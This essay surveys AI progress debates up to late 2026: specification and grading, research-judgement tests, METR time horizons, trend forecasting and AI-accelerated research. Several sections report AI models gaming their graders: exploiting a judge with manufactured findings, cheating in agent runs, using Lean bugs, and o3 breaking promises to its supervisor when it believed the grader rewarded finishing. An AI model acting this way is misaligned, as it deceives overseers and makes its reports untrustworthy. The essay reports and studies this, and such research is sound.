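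Developers can use another model as the judge, which makes grading fast again but lets the model in training exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. They tried two ways of scoring each investigation on its own. The model learned to exploit both, by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it had not established.

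Rosu and Wang had more success when a judge compared two investigations of the same target, and when they included harmless targets so that false alarms lost points. The small model then scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and did well on harder targets in a different software environment. So a model can practice on loosely judged work. But Rosu and Wang had planted the bad behavior themselves, so they knew the right answer in advance, whereas nobody knows it in advance for the branch in Lyon.

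### Kruer's argument after Navier–Stokes

In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, the blogger Jay Kruer argued in September 2026 that the Navier-Stokes proof is little evidence of how models will do at most work. He thinks models generalize only to tasks very similar to those in their training. He argues that developers can teach a model almost any specific task with a clear measure of success, but that small changes to the task lead to failure or to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way nobody intended.

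Kruer believes only a rigorous specification, written by an expert in the field, can prevent reward hacking. Few experts can write one, and doing so can cost more than doing the work from an informal description. He says a typical processor project has about three engineers working on specification and validation for every design engineer. Specifications also tend to change as people learn from doing the work.

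Mathematics is the best case because the theorem already specifies what must be proved. Mathematicians had examined the Navier–Stokes statement for decades, and the proof checker, Lean, was designed to reject false proofs. But Kruer notes that bugs in Lean have let models get invalid proofs accepted.

The alternative to a specification is human review, which is too slow for the amount that models produce. Reviewers also miss things. Kruer mentions xz, a widely used compression program, to which somebody added a backdoor after gaining the maintainer's trust. He concludes that in most fields a model will remain like a very quick intern. In his view, only three kinds of firm can let models work entirely alone: those that lose little when a model fails, those with a few narrow and well-guarded tasks (such as customer service), and those that already pay for rigorous validation (such as chip designers).

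### An example with expense claims

Suppose a company wants a model to approve travel expenses without supervision. The written policy requires receipts and an explanation of any exception, and limits hotels to $180 a night. The clerk who currently approves claims also follows unwritten rules. A $240 room is acceptable during a trade fair, when every hotel in town costs that much. A $30 lunch is suspicious if a colleague's claim shows that a client paid for the same meal.

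A developer could train a model using a program that enforces the page's rules. If the program rejects every room above $180, the model will learn to reject the trade-fair room. If the program accepts any room above that price with an explanation attached, the model may learn to write the explanations itself.

To prevent this, the finance manager could write down all the clerk's exceptions, which might take 80 hours at first and five hours a month afterwards. Or the manager could review every decision. At three minutes a claim, this would take 15 hours a month, so the model would save the company only five hours a month.

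In this example the specification saves 15 hours of the clerk's time each month, so the company recovers the initial 80 hours in less than six months. A firm with 20 claims a month would never recover them. So Kruer is right that specifying a task can take more work than doing it when the task is rare or its rules change quickly. But much office work is repetitive, and a software supplier can sell one specification to thousands of firms. Chip designers pay for validation because an error in a finished chip is expensive, which suggests that firms will pay for specifications when enough money is at stake.

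The manager can also check a sample instead of reviewing every decision. If 1% of 10,000 decisions are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one error, and that chance rises quickly with sample size. Sampling works badly when the errors look correct to the reviewer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises this problem for AI safety research. Even if no model is trying to sabotage the research, the results could look compelling but contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, and the people in charge would then be confident in wrong conclusions.

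Kruer's claim that only a rigorous specification can prevent reward hacking is weaker. The clerk does the job well from a one-page policy. People also game their targets, yet employers manage with rough instructions, spot checks and the threat of dismissal. A model that had learned the clerk's judgement from past decisions would not need the 80-hour specification either. So the whole argument depends on Kruer's view that models generalize narrowly.

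That view is hard to defend for mathematics after 2026, but it describes office work better. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the same standards as people. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer or competing models met Epoch's standard for an employee. A worker who meets about two-thirds of the requirements is useful but needs supervision, much as Kruer says.

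This evidence concerns whether a firm can let a model work unsupervised, which is a stricter standard than whether the model is improving. In Epoch's earlier, smaller trial, models failed every task. The tasks have changed since then, so the two trials don't establish a trend, but they show no sign of a plateau either.

### Judging research proposals

Choosing what to work on is one of the hardest parts of open-ended work to score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was highly confident and had scored the two proposals at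 least two points apart.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with that researcher on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%. Guessing would get 50%, and with only 92 pairs, chance can easily move a score by five points. Fable 5 was just above the range that guessing would explain, and every other model was within it, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general agent work. If training on checkable tasks had greatly improved research judgement, those two should have done much better than guessing.

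The test may understate what models can do. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, though the researchers had told them not to. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more computation for reasoning. A commenter on the *TASTE* post thought that neither people nor models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion.

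Human judgement of proposals isn't very reliable either. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The 77% comes from pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for their clear differences. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the test measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred project would have succeeded.

By contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra set a new record on *TasteVal* (2026), a test that compares models' taste in experiments with that of human experts. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects that the test may have more to do with designing experiments than with taste, and that some of its answers may have leaked.

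### Research with a score

Models do much better at research when somebody has already decided how to measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception, inventing facts, and agreeing with users who were wrong. For each kind, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and shared the score with the others.

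The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% on a test had closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined several tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of its parts is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on one test and ignoring another. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

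The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on larger models. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because each person submitted an idea without being able to test and revise it. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Suppose each agent idea had a 2% chance of being excellent and each human idea a 20% chance. Then 150 agent ideas would have a 95% chance of including at least one excellent idea, while four human ideas would have only a 59% chance. An agent with fairly poor judgement can win this way, as long as it has a reliable way to check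 which attempts worked.

This makes the result compatible with TASTE. Chen and colleagues chose the failures and the tests, and the scores replaced the judgement a researcher would normally need. In TASTE, the model had to choose before there were any results. Researchers who want agents to do more can therefore try to turn vague questions into measurable ones. But Chen and colleagues also found that methods an agent had developed against a single test did not generalize, and that 2.4% of the 1,601 agent runs involved cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

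### Skill, or pleasing the grader

Training on checkable tasks could teach a model both real skills, such as checking a calculation before relying on it, and a habit of working out what the grader will reward, and either could carry over to other work. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) calls this habit reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. An agent that spun in circles to collect points in a boat-racing game was reward hacking, but it had no concept of reward. A model that decides not to cheat because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

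A model that seeks reward and a model that works honestly behave the same whenever the grader rewards honest work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

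| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend on average across 14 coding tests, where the preferences were about harmless matters such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers, with no grader involved, the model's behavior changed much less over the training run. This suggests that training made o3 more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to instructions in general.

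The finding may not apply to every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. The effect may require more training than Olmo had, or depend on the tasks OpenAI used.

Two recent papers explain why such a habit might spread. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics, treating behaviors like genes that become more common if they help their carriers. Suppose a habit appears in 1% of a model's attempts, and each round of training multiplies its odds by 1.1 because attempts with the habit score slightly better. It will appear in 54% of attempts after 50 rounds and in more than 99% after 100. After fitting one constant to a single training run, the researchers could predict whether a misbehavior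 would become more or less common under different rewards, using only measurements from before reinforcement learning began.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) and tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework measures how strongly each part of training favors a given trait. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere.

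Training on many kinds of task favors general strategies over tricks that work on only one kind, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 rounds of training, and each round multiplies the odds of any habit that helps on that round's task by 1.01. If every round uses the same kind of task, the odds of a trick that works only on that kind rise about 21,000-fold, and so do the odds of a strategy that works on all kinds. If the developer instead runs ten rounds on each of 100 kinds, the trick's odds rise by only about 10%, while the general strategy's still rise about 21,000-fold.

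Planning ahead, checking one's work and guessing what the grader wants are all general strategies. The framework therefore gives reason to expect both useful skills and reward-seeking to carry over. Developers can also train good habits directly. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved a model's behavior in areas outside its training. The result held for one open model but was much weaker for others.

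A model that seeks reward can do excellent work as long as its grader can recognize excellent work. To please the grader of a proof, the model has to be right, but on a business plan it may learn to write whatever sounds convincing. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra this way, saying it solves extremely hard problems, often misunderstands what the user wants, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. He also reports that Astra scored 37.6% on a measure of how responsibly models handle work tasks, up from a previous best of 9.3%, mostly because it asked permission and kept personal data private. So newer training doesn't simply make models more capable at the expense of good conduct, although users' complaints suggest that scores overstate progress on open-ended work.

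### Patel's dilemma about learning on the job

People develop much of their judgement at work. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, its host, Dwarkesh Patel, compared instructing language models to an absurd way of teaching the saxophone. Each student tries once, makes a mistake and leaves, and the next tries to play from the teacher's notes on what went wrong. Patel's human editors improved because they noticed many small things about his audience and taste. A model could learn some of his preferences during a session, but it lost them when the session ended.

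Half a year later, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) turned this into a dilemma for AI companies in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. The companies were paying for many training environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. People can start an office job without first rehearsing every program they might use. Patel argued that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, this training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close.

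One reply is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one workplace. He describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification was a standard problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point because a laboratory can't build a new training program for every small task, and each laboratory prepares its slides differently.

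Others say that companies only need to train an AI researcher to discover how to make machines learn like people. Patel found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. This objection is weaker now because models with no lasting learning have solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for even longer. If researchers can measure how quickly a system learns a new job, agents could search for better designs as they did for training methods in Chen and colleagues' study.

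The dilemma also depends heavily on what "soon" means. A company that expects human-like learners in three years can still earn a lot in the meantime from models that can use Excel. Its spending shows that it doesn't expect such learners within a few months, which is compatible with AGI by 2030. Patel himself gave even odds that by 2032 a model would learn white-collar work as easily as a person does.

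### Can a frozen model learn?

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI that would learn the way brains do, argues that imitation can't produce a continual learner. Suppose a chess program begins with random moves and improves over a million games by adjusting its parameters. A developer trains a language model to predict the program's moves at every stage, then freezes the model and asks it to keep improving from where the program stopped. To succeed, the model would have to work out how the next million games would change the program's parameters, in effect simulating the whole learning process while its own parameters stay fixed. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to get the results of such learning is to do the learning itself, with parameters that change.

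Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters and gives it more skills, but developers normally run it before release, on tasks they have chosen and can score. The model still has no way to add new skills by itself.

Defenders of language models can answer that a frozen model still learns from its context, the text it can read while working. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with games that have no instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. R&D World reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the test launched in 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when its software preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. It used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed.

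ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* admits that the test's designers had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines. The games also resemble the unfamiliar device that would test Farrell and Gopnik's comparison of models to libraries, and the result counts against the idea that models can't learn by experimenting. But each game is short and has fixed rules, so mastering one doesn't show that a model can get better at an office job over six months.

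Memory files might extend this kind of learning. Patel doubted that written summaries could hold enough, and he had seen Claude Code undo a hard-won improvement because its summary left out the reason for it. Yet the agents in Chen and colleagues' study worked much like his saxophone students. Each attempt began in a new session with notes on what the agent had tried and how it had scored, and results improved steadily for many hours. Notes are evidently enough when the lesson can be put into words and confirmed by a score. They may work much less well for the biologist's sense of what a macrophage looks like.

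A third answer is to keep changing the parameters after release. Replying to Patel in 2025, a writer on the *AI 2027* forecast expected developers to retrain models every week, and eventually every day, on records of real work. Ryan Greenblatt argued that people probably learn on the job through something like reinforcement learning, by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. He thought current models judged their own work less reliably than people do and learned less from each experience, but that both were differences of degree and already shrinking.

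Greenblatt's answer raises the difficulty with checkable tasks again, because a model that retrains itself on its own judgments will improve only if those judgments are good. TASTE suggests that they are still poor for research plans. Byrnes's argument does not rule out this approach, since he objects to learning by imitation with frozen parameters, and a model that developers retrain daily is not frozen. Whether it would still count as a language model is partly a question of definition.

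### Companies betting on other designs

Several prominent researchers have left large AI companies to look for better ways for AI to learn. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, works on world models, which learn to predict what will happen in an environment. His designs predict a summary of the next state instead of every pixel or word, because he thinks most details are unpredictable and don't matter. David Silver, who led AlphaZero at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of human text. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence has revealed little about its methods, but he told Patel in November 2025 that models generalize far worse than people do. He described his goal as a system that starts as a very good student and learns jobs after release.

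These companies show that some of the best-informed people in the field share the sceptics' doubts, though investors can easily back both these companies and the makers of language models. The companies' designs may also need help with open-ended work. AlphaZero could learn from experience because the rules of chess determine who has won. A system that learns from experience in an office will need some way to tell whether a plan was good, and a different network design doesn't provide one by itself.

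## How to tell a plateau from continued progress

A company building a replacement for language models will do best if language models are about to stall, so its investors would like to predict a stall. Checking whether the line on a chart of progress is bending may not help them, because a curve that is about to flatten can look almost the same as one that isn't.

### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

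Something grows exponentially if it grows by the same proportion in every period. An S-curve starts in the same way, then slows, and finally levels off at a ceiling. In the simplest kind, the growth rate at any moment is

r × (1 − x/K)

where *x* is the current level, *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the rate at the start. At 1% of the ceiling, the curve still grows at 99% of its original rate. At half the ceiling, the rate has halved. The table compares three curves that start at 1 and at first double every period.

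| Periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 24.4 |
| 8 | 256 | 249.6 | 72.1 |

After three periods, the lowest curve is less than 7% below the exponential, a gap smaller than the error in most measures of AI. Even after eight periods, hardly anyone could tell a ceiling of 10,000 from no ceiling. This is one reason METR doesn't fit S-curves to its data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that small differences early in such a curve can lead to very different ceilings, and that METR had seen no sign of a slowdown.

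In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted S-curves to METR's data and predicted that progress was about to level off. The think tank FAI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the same day, continuing the exponential trend. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, lists this prediction first among similar mistakes. In other examples, the United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters did the same for the growth of solar power. These forecasters were right that the trends must end, but they couldn't infer the timing from that.

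The post also describes a real plateau in the airspeed record. Engineers pushed propellers to their limit, then turbojets, then ramjets. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next kind of engine. Someone who followed only propeller planes would have announced the plateau far too early, much as people who followed only pretraining did in 2024.

### A rule of thumb for trends nobody understands

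For a trend whose causes are a mystery, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has continued already. Suppose a trend has run for 6 years, and we observe it at a random moment in its life. That moment is equally likely to fall anywhere between the start and the end. The trend will last at least 2 more years if its whole life is at least 8 years, which means that at most 6/8 of its life has passed. The chance of this is

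6 / (6 + 2) = 75%

The post dates the scaling of language models from 2019, seven years ago, and so gives a 22% chance that the trend will end within two years. By the same reasoning, the trend has an even chance of lasting six more years.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date. The estimated chance of lasting two more years is 50% if reasoning models are treated as a new trend that began in 2024, but 97% if the trend is dated from the first neural networks of the late 1950s. The rule also assumes that people ask at a random point in a trend's life, but they often ask because the trend has become famous or run into trouble, and both tend to happen late.

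The rule fails most clearly when somebody understands the cause of a trend. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 740 kHz in 1971, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz in 2004, about 5,000 times faster. From this history alone, the rule would have given the trend a 94% chance (33/35) of lasting two more years, but the trend ended almost at once. The power a chip uses is roughly proportional to its clock speed multiplied by the square of its voltage. For decades, each generation of smaller transistors had needed less voltage, which allowed higher speeds. By 2004, engineers could hardly lower the voltage any further, because very small transistors leak current even when they are off. Higher speeds now meant more heat. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop chips ran at only about 6 GHz.

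Anyone who understood the heat problem could have ignored the 94%. But computers kept getting faster, because manufacturers began putting several processors on each chip. For language models, the nearest equivalents to heat are the limits on data and money, which constrain growth in size but not every other kind of improvement. So 75% is a reasonable first guess for someone who knows nothing about AI, and anyone who knows more should adjust it.

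### METR's time horizons

METR gives agents more than a hundred software tasks, normally with six attempts at each, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks against the clock. It then fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two figures imply that *b* is about 0.8, so the curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete about 94% of five-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

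*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the horizon had reached about a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra. If a week means 40 hours, that is more than four doublings since GPT-5. Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, while METR (2026) had calculated 131 days, or about 4.3 months, for the period since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of the computing budget. Doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not begun by November.

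The measure's main weakness is that METR ran short of tasks hard enough for the best models. It warned in May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Understanding AI points out that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress, so nobody could tell from such an estimate whether models had stopped improving for a year.

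METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. The models did badly on the judgement tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

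The trend depends on METR's figures for how long tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in these figures could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%, so the chart shows the speed of progress more reliably than the level. Equal steps on the chart may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed 30 minutes before GPT-5, so the later doublings came on the harder part of the scale.

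For long tasks, horizons might grow faster than ability. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* mentions the argument that a model which can plan and correct its errors over several weeks already has most of what it needs to work for several months.

The horizon also depends on how tidy the work is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about agents doing real work inside the companies. For the same models at 80% success, the chart-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam acknowledges several objections, including that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. But other figures from OpenAI also point to a large gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour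 research tasks without help. On this work, the 50% horizon is evidently a few hours rather than a week. This supports what Ruthenis said in 2025 about tidy test environments. Naam argues that progress on untidy work is much slower than forecasts based on METR's chart predict, but these figures don't show that it has stopped.

### Indexes, exams and output per hour

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the shortage of hard tasks by combining many tests. Its model assumes roughly that

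score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where *C* is the capability of the model, *D* is the difficulty of the test and *s* describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI can then compare two models that never took the same test, and can add harder tests when the old ones become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the index in November 2026, but as Hong found, neither met Epoch's standard for an employee.

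Epoch AI also looked for a recent acceleration and found one on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It found none on a programming test that gave models no outside tools, though it had too little early data on that test to be sure. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is hard to check.

An index has no natural units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially or plateauing without a scale on which every step represents the same amount of ability. Suppose the best model scores 130, 140 and 150 in three successive years. These scores are consistent with exponential progress, if each ten points doubles what a model can do, and with a slowdown, if the last ten points added only a little ability. A complete stop would be easier to recognize, because the best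 score would stay the same on any scale, provided the tests were still hard enough to detect improvement.

Steady progress can look like a plateau as test scores approach 100%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, the best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced the exam in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools. The best model's odds of answering correctly had risen 33-fold in 22 months, from about 1:11.5 to about 2.9:1. Another 33-fold rise over the same length of time would bring the score to about 99%, a gain of 25 points instead of 66, even though the odds had improved just as fast. Flawed questions would probably keep the score from getting that high. The exam also consists of questions with short, definite answers, so a high score is little evidence of good judgement.

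Productivity statistics come closest to measuring what most people care about. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the previous two years. That November, the economist Jason Furman described the signs of productivity gains from AI as "debatable and not large". People who think test scores have little to do with useful work can cite these figures.

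Productivity statistics are too coarse and too slow to show when a plateau began. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on a tenth of all work. Total hours fall by about 1%, and if this takes two years, productivity growth rises by half a percentage point a year, which ordinary fluctuations can easily hide. Companies may also take years to use an ability AI already has. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives only even odds that AI will do half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them.

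A better method might be to give some people an old model and others a new one, then compare what they achieve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This method measures how much a model helps with real work, but so far only on one task with a clear score.

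### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

AI companies increasingly use models to build better models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure the effect. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would soon stop it.

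Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Data from public models alone is weaker evidence, because it also fits a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the published data, including some unreleased models, and found that it fits a jump followed by a smaller acceleration, to about 1.63 times the earlier pace.

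In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that AI had brought no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of the production code, according to Decrypt. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, but this figure doesn't show how much faster the work went. If all changes used to take equal time, and those 88% still took as long as before while the rest took none, the work would go only 1.14 times faster. But a person who only steers may spend ten minutes on a change that used to take a day.

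On November 29, The News International published an interview in which DeepMind's chief called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. This seems to contradict the statement from six weeks earlier. A company's chief has commercial reasons to make its AI sound powerful, and things may also have changed in between. But both statements could be true of the same period if AI kept progress from slowing.

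Using AI to do AI research could hide a plateau. Suppose each point on a capability index takes 10% more research effort than the one before. With a constant staff, the eleventh point takes 2.6 times as long as the first. If models become useful enough to raise the total research effort by 10% with every point, each point takes the same time and the index rises at a steady rate. Once the models' contribution stops growing, the slowdown appears. Predicting it would require knowing how much research and computation each gain took, and companies publish little of this information.

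The loop could also postpone a plateau without preventing it. Suppose AI-led research raises the index by 10 points, the resulting models add 9 more, and the next models add 8.1, with each gain 90% of the last. The first few rounds look like steady progress, but the total gain never exceeds 100 points. If each gain were 110% of the last, progress would speed up until something else limited it.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. He thinks the recent speed-up shows that the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The second link is less certain because researchers need computation to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips may limit research however much skilled labour is available. Davidson argues that a doubling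 of speed rules out the strictest version of this objection but not a bottleneck that appears later.

### A scorecard

The table scores predictions by Ruthenis and Lunt, and some optimistic ones, as of December 2026. The optimistic predictions come from OpenAI and from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published in April 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" on schedule, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. A prediction counts as too vague if two fair-minded people could disagree about whether it had come true. A prediction that something won't happen can fail before its deadline but can't be confirmed until then.

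| Source | Prediction | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Bear Case* | Pretraining will keep making progress | Borne out | OpenAI's loss has fallen faster since February 2026 |
| *A Bear Case* | GPT-5 will be a smaller advance than GPT-4.5 was | Too vague | Ruthenis named no measure and discounted test scores in advance |
| *A Bear Case* | The case for other views will "evaporate" by the end of 2025 | Failed | In October he still gave them 20% |
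| *A Bear Case* | Reports of AI innovating by itself will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Failed | Mathematicians confirmed many of the 2026 results |
| *A Bear Case* | Longer chains of thought will not solve mathematics | Too vague | AI resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems, but "solve" has no definition |
| *A Bear Case* | Language models will still be only tools in the 2030s | Not yet due | |
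| Lunt | AI will stay on task much longer without supervision | Borne out | Agents have worked for days on mathematics and research |
| Lunt | AI will make important scientific breakthroughs only by accident | Failed | The 2026 proofs, if mathematics counts as science |
| Lunt | AI will not be "meaningfully self-improving" | Too vague | METR's and DeepMind's findings point in different directions |
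| Lunt | Nothing "particularly scary" will happen | Too vague | People disagree about what is scary |
| Lunt | AI will not outperform most AI researchers or programmers | Not yet due | |
| Lunt | People will broadly acknowledge that language models are plateauing | Not yet due | Little sign of it so far |
| *AI 2027* | A score of 85% on SWE-bench, a programming test, by August 2025 | Failed | The best score was about 75% |
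| *AI 2027* | Superhuman programmers by March 2027 | Not yet due | |
| OpenAI | An automated research intern by September 2026 | Too vague | The definition includes no success rate |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Not yet due | |

An early scorecard is unfair to Lunt because most of his predictions say that something won't happen by the end of 2027, so they can be proven wrong before then but not right. The two clear failures about discovery are still serious because they concern the ability that he and Ruthenis thought language models lacked. Both men also benefit from having several predictions judged "too vague" to score. A stricter judge would probably fail Ruthenis on mathematics, because he later changed his view.

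The optimists' record is mixed too. In 2025, progress on the programming test used in *AI 2027* was behind the scenario's schedule, but Mowshowitz calculates that the twofold speed-up at Anthropic came several months earlier than the scenario predicted. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who follows this question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Moving the goalposts

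In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, written a week after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Aaronson (2026) accuses sceptics of playing a "neverending shell game". Whenever AI does something dramatic, he says, they claim that nobody doubted it could and name another feat that would impress them. Aaronson writes that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed on the warning signs: AI agents breaking out of containment and hacking websites together, and AI solving Millennium problems. He thinks honest sceptics should now accept the conclusion they would have drawn from these signs in 2006.

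The charge is fairer against anyone who first called theorem-proving unimportant in September 2026 than against Ruthenis or Lunt. Ruthenis did downgrade the Millennium problems as evidence, but he published the change and his reasons eleven months before an AI system solved one. Lunt wrote a long list of predictions with a deadline, which makes it hard for him to change them later.

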